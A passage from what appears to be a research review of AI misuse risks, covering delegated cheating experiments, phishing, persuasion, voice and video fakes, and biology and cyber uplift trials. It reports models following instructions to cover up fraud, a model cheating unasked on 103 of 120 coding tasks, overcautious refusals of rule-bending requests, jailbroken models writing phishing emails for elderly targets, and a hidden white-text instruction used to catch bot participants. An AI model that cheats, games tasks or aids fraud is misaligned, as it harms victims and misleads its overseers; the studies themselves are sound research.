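Study 4 replaced the die with a tax game in which cheating also deprived a charity of money. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Someone who earned a dollar would keep 65 cents after declaring all of it, or the whole dollar after declaring nothing.

This time the 695 principals did ask machines for slightly more cheating. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines 82.9%. Köbis and colleagues note that even a two-point drop in declared income could cost a tax authority a lot. But independent readers saw no difference in dishonesty between the two sets of instructions.

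The agents again differed more. When principals asked them to declare nothing, they responded as follows:

| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4 declared the full income exactly as often as the human agents did, although people often describe the result as humans refusing and machines obeying. The difference was that many human agents cheated only a little when the principal had asked them to cheat completely. Partial cheating still costs the Red Cross money, though less than full cheating does.

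### Two mechanisms

Machines could increase dishonesty by easing the conscience of the person who delegates a task, or by replacing a human accomplice who might have refused. These effects matter in different situations.

Far more people cheated through a program than in person. But compared with asking another human, asking a machine made no detectable difference in the die-roll task and a difference of two percentage points in the tax game. Most of the moral relief seems to come from delegating the task at all, whether to a human or a machine. Someone whose bookkeeper is already willing to help them cheat would therefore gain little more relief from using a chatbot. Most people have no bookkeeper, however, and Köbis and colleagues expect cheap machine agents to increase dishonesty simply because people will delegate more often.

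GPT-4's obedience matters only when the principal needs an accomplice. A participant who wants to misreport a die roll can do so alone, so the obedience adds nothing to what that person could already do. It matters more in a large fraud, which needs many helpers, because the human agents in these experiments refused or watered down most of the worst requests. This second mechanism is therefore more relevant to organised crime, and the first to petty cheating by ordinary people with mixed motives, whom Morrow's account of neutrality largely left aside.

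People may also look for agents that will cheat for them. In a supplementary study, principals saw the past reports of several agents and chose one. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. However, 74% of principals in both Study 3 and Study 4 said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. These tasks only involved reporting ten numbers or one sum of money, and principals might feel differently about a long tax return.

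### Small stakes and online participants

The most anyone could gain by cheating in the die-roll task was 25 cents, at the expense of a research team, and few people would feel much guilt about that. The tax game had a victim that the participants cared about, but cheats in both games faced no risk of prison and never met the person they harmed. The experiments are good evidence that the form of an instruction can affect how much people cheat. They don't measure how many people would commit a serious fraud because a machine made it feel less like their own act.

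All the human participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* warns that such participants can now have an AI agent complete an entire study, including the consent form. To detect bots in Study 4, Köbis and colleagues hid an instruction in white text on white, telling the reader to name hazelnut as a favourite ice cream. They excluded 41 of 993 principals as probable bots, and another 257 whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the tax task. Newer agents are better at spotting such traps, so later repeats of these experiments may be harder to trust.

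The experiments also can't show how a society changes once many people delegate. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a separate effect in which AI agents change which kinds of behaviour are advantageous and so, over time, how common moral people are in the population, without weakening anyone's conscience.

### Newer models

Köbis and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are the results most likely to be out of date. Tests of newer models used different tasks and show large differences between models.

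*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models that were told to protect a company's profits in a scenario that involved covering up fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, seven of them systematically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the four that resisted, although it had complied with nearly every request to cheat on the die rolls. A model's willingness to cheat for a few cents is evidently a poor guide to whether it will help with a serious crime.

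Models were more reluctant in other tests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) asked 18 models to help users get around rules. When there was no special reason to break the rule, 17 of them helped in at most 10% of cases, while Grok-4 helped in about a third. Many also refused when the rule came from an illegitimate authority. Reluctant models may therefore refuse people who have good reasons to break a rule as well as those who have bad ones.

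Like Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol has acted differently from its stated choices. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), it never chose the dishonest shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. Nobody had asked it to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts at the same tasks, and almost always reported the problem.

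*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) describes the test closest to ordinary office work. Nine current models acted for an auditor and estimated items such as a manufacturer's bad debts. Somebody then disputed the estimate without offering evidence. When the client's finance chief wanted a lower figure, which would make profits look better, the models gave way in only 2 of 371 trials. When he also hinted at a job for the auditor, they referred the matter to a senior colleague in 611 of 742 trials.

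The pressure was much milder than an order to cheat, and auditing has explicit rules against giving in to a client. Some models gave in more often to the auditor's own boss than to the client. Among open-weight models, Qwen3.8 27B lowered its estimate for the boss in 43 of 48 trials, and Gemma 4 31B did so in all 38. The six models from OpenAI and Anthropic lowered their estimates for the boss or a colleague in only 10 of 538 trials.

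## Experiments on deception and persuasion with generated text, voices, images and video

A model that writes a fraudulent email adds to the harm only if the email fools somebody. To find out how often generated content deceives or persuades people, researchers have sent generated emails to volunteers and employees, had models argue with people, and asked people to judge cloned voices and synthetic video.

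### Phishing emails

A phishing email tries to get the reader to click a link or give away a password, and spear phishing tailors the email to one person. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, researchers recruited 101 people in and around universities in 2024, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. They said they would send targeted marketing emails, and didn't mention phishing or that they would track clicks. They then divided the participants at random into four groups:

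| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited until it got past filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent by an AI tool | 54% |
| Written by the AI tool, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for experts and the tool could differ by 20 points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven because the experts sent one email about research jobs to their whole group, while the tool searched the web for each person and wrote to them about their own work. When the researchers did the tool's job by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person. The tool did it for about four cents. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, gives the same click rates.

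The AI emails did worse in a much larger test. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes phishing emails targeting 7,741 employees of the German university TU Braunschweig as part of its regular anti-phishing training. A program looked up email addresses on the web, and fairly small open-weight models turned the results into a profile and then an email. For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 emails by hand, spending five minutes researching and two minutes writing each one.

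| Email | Recipients | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 3.7% |

The models' personalised emails got less than half as many clicks per email as the human's, but nearly three times as many as the generic emails. Part of the gain over the generic emails probably comes from differences in who received each kind. Most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the search had found nothing, and these people clicked on only 3% to 4% of them. Staff with a public profile clicked on 3.3% to 7.6% of the generic emails, depending on the email and the length of the profile. Personalisation therefore probably came closer to doubling the click rate than to tripling it.

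Who wrote the generic emails made little difference. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reported a similar result from an experiment on about 9,000 employees of another university. The story in the email can matter much more. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of simulated phishing, describes an older trial on 7,225 students in which 13.3% clicked on average, but 37.3% clicked when the email threatened their course registration. Click rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

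More personal information doesn't always help the attacker. Staff with the longest public profiles clicked on 6.3% of the models' personalised emails, compared with more than 12% for everyone else. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and dropped many of the specific details. Staff with long profiles may also be more careful.

In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated emails that GPT-4o wrote with four levels of detail, from the name of their workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that people said they would click, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Participants knew every email was fake, so their answers are better for comparing emails than for predicting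 real clicks.

Older people are frequent targets of fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked. Such emails can therefore fool older people, but the study had no human-written emails for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether AI made them more effective.

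### More clicks without more skill

Suppose a fraudster has $100 to spend and values his own time at $20 an hour. The click rates and costs from the two experiments would give him the following results:

| Method | Cost per email | Emails | Click rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 experiment, by hand | $11.33 | 9 | 54% | 5 |
| 2024 experiment, AI tool | $0.04 | 2,500 | 54% | 1,350 |
| Braunschweig, by hand | $2.33 | 43 | 24.2% | 10 |
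| Braunschweig, models | $0.03 | 3,333 | 10.0% | 333 |

In the 2024 experiment, the tool had the same success rate as the expert but got more than 250 times as many clicks for the same money. This is amplification by volume, because the whole gain comes from making more attempts. In Braunschweig, the models did much worse than the human but still got about 32 times as many clicks. A fraudster who can't write a convincing email himself gets better emails from these models as well as more of them.

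These ratios exaggerate what the model adds, because a fraudster without one could send a single template to 3,333 people instead of writing 43 emails by hand. At the 4.1% click rate for the human-written template, he would get about 137 clicks. The models would get him about 2.4 times as many, not 32 times. This is the fairer measure of marginal risk, at least for the small models that Czybik and colleagues used. They expect better models to get higher click rates, and the 24.2% rate for the human-written emails shows how much room there is to improve.

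### From a click to a loss

Nobody in these experiments could lose money. Anyone who clicked saw an explanation or a survey. In a real scam, the victim would still have to enter a password or make a payment, and someone might intervene first. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's test said he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. The experiments didn't measure what share of clicks would end in a loss, or whether that share is the same for emails written by humans and by AI.

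Asking for consent also changes how people behave. The Braunschweig staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, and Czybik and colleagues cite earlier research in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them. In the 2024 experiment, the volunteers were expecting emails from a study they had joined, which may have made them less suspicious. But only 60 of the 101 claimed their gift or clicked a link, so some may never have read the email. The absolute click rates could therefore be too high or too low. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, because these conditions affect every group.

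### A week of messages

Romance scammers spend weeks gaining a victim's trust before they ask for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated this stage with 22 volunteers, who each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that made typing errors and waited before answering. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% (roughly ten people) did so for the program and 18% (roughly four) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the program more.

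These numbers are small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a model can keep up a friendship by text for a week and do at least as well as a beginner, but not that it outperforms a professional.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed people who had worked in scam compounds, who said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. The weeks of intimate conversation in these scams require much more text than selling a patio set, which may explain why Squire's estimate for the furniture scam was only 2.5 cents per payment. The interviews ended in 2025, and models have become cheaper since then.

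### Winning an argument

Most persuasion experiments concern political opinions. For *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. That would raise a 50% probability to about 65%. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

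This suggested that personal data was the main danger, but a much larger study found otherwise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average shift was about 9 points, and the researchers measured how much different changes to the model added:

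| Change | Extra shift in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data about the listener | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a later one, about the same size but with different post-training | 3.50 |

The estimate for personal data is more reliable than Salvi and colleagues' because the sample was much larger, although the experiments also differed in design. Personal details may help more in phishing than in changing somebody's mind about taxes because they make an email look genuine.

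The number of factual claims mattered most. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The claims did not have to be true. The later version of GPT-4o became more persuasive when told to rely on information, but only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

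A small, inexpensive model can be persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most convincing, and used it to choose replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of the earlier version of GPT-4o.

### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled persuaders who had money at stake, including debaters and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm.

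| Human persuader | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come largely from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed and length, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. As with phishing emails, this is largely amplification by volume, but here the extra volume is within one conversation and makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

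The effect extended to money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. At the rate the researchers paid, the canvasser's ten minutes cost about £23, while Squire's simulated sales conversations cost about 1.5 cents each. But giving part of an unexpected pound to a famous charity is very different from sending savings to a stranger.

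Most of the change in opinion had faded by a follow-up five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters for a political campaign that needs people to remember an argument on election day, but much less for a fraudster, who only has to be convincing until the victim pays.

In all these experiments the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) suggests that few people would do so without payment. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement for a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, only 73, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two statements to it. The study estimates that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for human campaigning. That saving is much smaller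 than the saving for phishing emails, because the campaign still has to find people who are willing to talk.

### Cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, people recognised the generated ones only about 60% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners tended to label clones as human, even though the researchers had made them cheaply from limited recordings.

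Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested whether 22 people could tell AI voices from human ones. They played 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half AI and half human, from scripts they had written for the opening of fraudulent calls about banks, taxes, lotteries and prizes. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The test used only two AI voices and two human speakers, and the human speakers may well have sounded artificial because they were reading a script aloud, including written "uhs" and "ums". The AI voices were standard commercial ones, not clones, so the result applies to calls that impersonate a stranger, such as a bank clerk, but not to calls that impersonate a relative.

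Whether the voice is artificial matters less to the grandmother than whether it is her grandson's. She knows his voice much better than participants in a listening test know a stranger's, but she may also be frightened, and the phone line may be poor. These tests also compare clones with genuine recordings rather than with a fraudster's own voice, so they can't measure how much more convincing cloning makes the call.

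*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which a program called ViKing phoned volunteers who had not been told that the caller was a machine. According to Bhatti and colleagues, ViKing got sensitive information out of people at substantial rates. But the researchers had invented that information for the experiment, so the volunteers risked nothing by giving it away.

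### Synthetic images and video

Epoch AI's Midjourney figures show that people have become worse at recognising generated pictures, and their accuracy is now close to chance. The same seems to be happening with video. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people each judged 20 clips and were right 75.3% of the time. Some clips were only partly fake, and obvious changes of style were the easiest to spot.

People did worse in several tests from 2026. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers judged real and generated footage, including crisis events. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judged 22 clips. For *Synthetic Realities* (2026), Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim tested untrained viewers on historical, film and nature scenes.

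| Test | Generated clips recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| *Reality Perception Gap* | 44.5% | 66.9% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, clips made from a text description | 43% | 64% |

Both columns matter, because someone who called every clip fake would catch all the fakes. Viewers in *Reality Perception Gap* judged 44.5% of the generated clips to be fake, but also 33.1% of the real ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. The tests used different clips, so they don't show a reliable trend over time. Even within Sarfraz and colleagues' test, viewers recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still picture, compared with 43% of those made from text. This gap may partly reflect which of the team's three video generators made the clips.

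Mistaking real footage for fake can also do harm, for example if people ignore a genuine video of a flood. In the crisis test, reviewers mislabeled 22.8% of real clips as AI-generated.

These tests don't compare generated video with footage that people staged or edited to deceive, so they can't show whether AI fakes deceive viewers better than human ones. They also reveal little about what viewers do next. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) found that people who overestimated their ability to recognise generated video were more likely to say they would share it, although this doesn't show that overconfidence made them more willing to share. Some harms hardly depend on whether viewers are fooled. For example, a fake nude picture can humiliate a schoolgirl even if all her classmates know it is fake.

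### Whether warnings and training help

Training seems to help more against familiar tricks than against personalised ones. In the Braunschweig university's 2024 exercises, 5% to 7% of staff clicked on generic emails. That rate fell to about 4% in Czybik and colleagues' study, though holidays and unused accounts may explain part of the drop. The personalised emails still had a 10% click rate, even though the university had told staff to expect phishing and given them training material.

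Training has done little to help people detect generated speech. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), people in a 2023 experiment caught about 73% of fake speech, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to generated voices but did not make listeners better at recognising them. Longer or better-designed training might work.

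Labels may not protect people from persuasion either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive. In their own experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

For video, a general warning could make people more suspicious without making them more accurate, so they would reject more real clips along with the fakes. Software has the same trouble catching fakes without rejecting real clips. *Reality Perception Gap* also tested seven conventional detectors. With false alarms limited to one per hundred real clips, the best detector caught 14% of the fakes.

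Advice that doesn't depend on spotting a fake, such as ringing the grandson back, works as well against a perfect clone as against a bad one.

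## Trials of whether models give unskilled people dangerous abilities

Almost anyone can send a fraudulent email, but few people can grow a virus or break into a computer network. Someone who wants to do that kind of harm usually has to spend years learning how, or find an expert willing to help. If a model can replace the training or the expert, more people will be able to do serious harm. Researchers test this possibility with uplift trials.

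### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who lack a skill and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use a model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able and motivated, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) calls this method the gold standard for measuring how much a model helps its users, but adds that it is slow and expensive.

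Suppose 30% of people succeed with a model and 20% succeed without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, and people with the model are 1.5 times as likely to succeed. Many papers give an odds ratio instead. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Here they are 30/70 with the model and 20/80 without it, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the corresponding ratio of success rates, which makes the effect look bigger.

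Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, so they use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills, written plans graded by experts, or practice computers with deliberate security flaws. They must also choose which version of the model to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that measuring the most a model can do may require giving participants a version without safeguards. A trial of the ordinary product measures what a typical user would get from it.

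The earliest large studies, OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4 with 100 people and a RAND exercise from the same period, found no significant effect on planning biological attacks (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). The models they tested were so much weaker than current ones that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

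*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of hands-on biology, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

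The participants received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory skills. They were given a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, many of them unnecessary, and had to work out the rest. One group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked their questions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

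| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. They may have helped with growing cells, where the group with models also finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of people who reached each step was larger in the group with models for 21 of them.

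Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models could have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them, although the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned in advance.

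The participants' behaviour helps explain the small effect. Those with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. For the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies, and a beginner is unlikely to notice such mistakes. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

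### What a null result can rule out

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, or about 31 people and 14 people, but only four succeeded with models and five without. Chance matters a great deal with numbers this small. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher success rate.

If the models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%, so we would expect nine or ten successes with models and five without. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. Even if the models had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

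The models may therefore have made a difference, even though the trial found no significant one. But about 95% of novices failed even with eight weeks, a free laboratory and the best models of the time. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with models. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose researcher was a senior author of the trial, reports that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

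The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is only weak evidence against the possibility that they doubled a small chance of success, which also matters for pandemic risk. If 1,000 untrained people tried, a rise from 6.6% to 12.4% would mean 58 more successes. The real numbers would be much lower, because participants didn't have to find a laboratory or buy supplies, and they practised the steps separately instead of completing a whole project.

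Researchers disagree about what to do when successes are this rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, concludes that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stricter statistics instead. It advises researchers to report the size of an effect with its interval, and to accept a new causal claim only if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 0.5% of the time. The cell-growing result does not meet that standard even among regular attenders, for whom the figure was 2.5%.

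Describing people's attempts can help explain why they fail, as the wrong DNA sequences show, but it can't replace a control group. Without one, Hong and colleagues might have credited the models with the 69% success rate at growing cells, even though 55% of people succeeded with only the internet.

### Biology problems on a computer

Models helped novices much more in a trial that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of computer-based problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some were multiple-choice questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, and others required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

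Zhang and colleagues report that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large gain, and even the bottom of the odds ratio's interval is well above 1.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who used the internet but no models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed this comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Answering such questions is also a small part of a virologist's job, so scoring well on them doesn't necessarily mean a novice could do the rest of it.

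The one clear exception was a long virology design task, in which novices scored 53% with models and 58% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key paper, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage because nobody had to search for the method. Some models also refused to help with this task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the exception is weak evidence about where the gains come from.

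Models alone often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Someone who copied that model's answers would have scored nearly twice the novices' average. The trial therefore measured both the models' ability and people's skill in using them, and people who learn when to trust a model could gain more.

### Why the two trials disagree

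Participants in both trials could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, among others, so the strength of the models doesn't explain the difference between the trials. The control groups also had about the same room to improve, since both succeeded only about 5% to 7% of the time.

The most obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires hands-on knowledge. A model can explain how to keep a dish of cells free of bacteria, but the novice still has to do it without touching the wrong thing. A correct answer completed the task in Zhang and colleagues' trial, but novices in the laboratory still had to carry out the work and could spoil it at any step.

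But lack of manual skill can't be the whole explanation. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult for people without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. That task also showed the clearest sign that models helped. The DNA task went badly partly because the models made mistakes in planning, which can be done at a desk. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, researchers have overstated how much a lack of hands-on knowledge holds people back, and the cell-growing result gives some support to that view.

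The trials also counted success differently. Hong and colleagues' main measure was whether each participant completed all three core tasks, so someone who completed only two counted as a failure. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question, which produces a more precise estimate than a single pass or fail per person. Participants could also make progress on one question without having solved the previous one.

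Zhang and colleagues' sample was weaker, however. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Comparing people with themselves allows for differences in ability, but ten people are a small group from which to generalise about novices. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually just one each, either with or without models. Some participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts, which may have helped them get better answers. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using models, but people who then used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

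The UK AI Security Institute found a different pattern in its own laboratory research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The report does not give the number of participants or the success rate of a control group, so it does not show how much of the novices' success was due to the model. Novices who interacted with the model more may also have been more persistent, and might have done better anyway.

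UK AISI found that non-experts who used models to write a laboratory protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions, had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This resembles Zhang and colleagues' result for the same kind of work, but writing a protocol doesn't show that the writer can carry it out.

Using a model does not always make non-experts' written attack plans much better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used a model. The model produced what the researchers called material uplift only for radiological weapons, and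 the smallest gains were in biology. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and the revised model stayed below the limits in a repeat test.

There were so few positive results partly because Gupta and colleagues defined a material improvement strictly. It had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they used it to revise an old one. Nobody can test whether such a plan would work, so all the grades are experts' guesses.

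Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies. The 1.42 and the 4.16 measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Together, though, they suggest that in 2025 models helped novices much more with finding and using information than with completing a long series of physical tasks.

### Attacks on practice computers

Computer attacks need no laboratory, so a model might help novices with them as much as it did with Zhang and colleagues' problems. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to test this. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report on a trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants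 worked on practice systems and tried to complete three attack chains, each a series of challenges that together make up an attack.

Overall, the models had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed the chains. Almost everyone failed the harder ones, with or without AI. Hong and colleagues had the same problem with their core tasks. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, a trial can show that the help was not enough, but not whether it brought people closer to succeeding.

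On the easiest chain, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. This fits a pattern from other fields, in which AI helps the least skilled most. But Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence for it limited, and the difference may be due to chance.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. The researchers think the models did more to teach novices some basics and encourage them to continue than to improve their performance throughout. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not significant either, and they leave out everyone who gave up. If AI helped some slower people to finish, the figures would understate how much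 it sped people up.

Unlike the participants in the virus trial, these people often met refusals. Half of those with AI had at least one request turned down, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models' knowledge and safeguards, so it can't show how much the same people would have achieved with an unfiltered model.

### When the machine does the work itself

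In June 2026, RAND published a very different result for the same challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer, check the results and try again. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the fees for all the challenges totalled less than $20.

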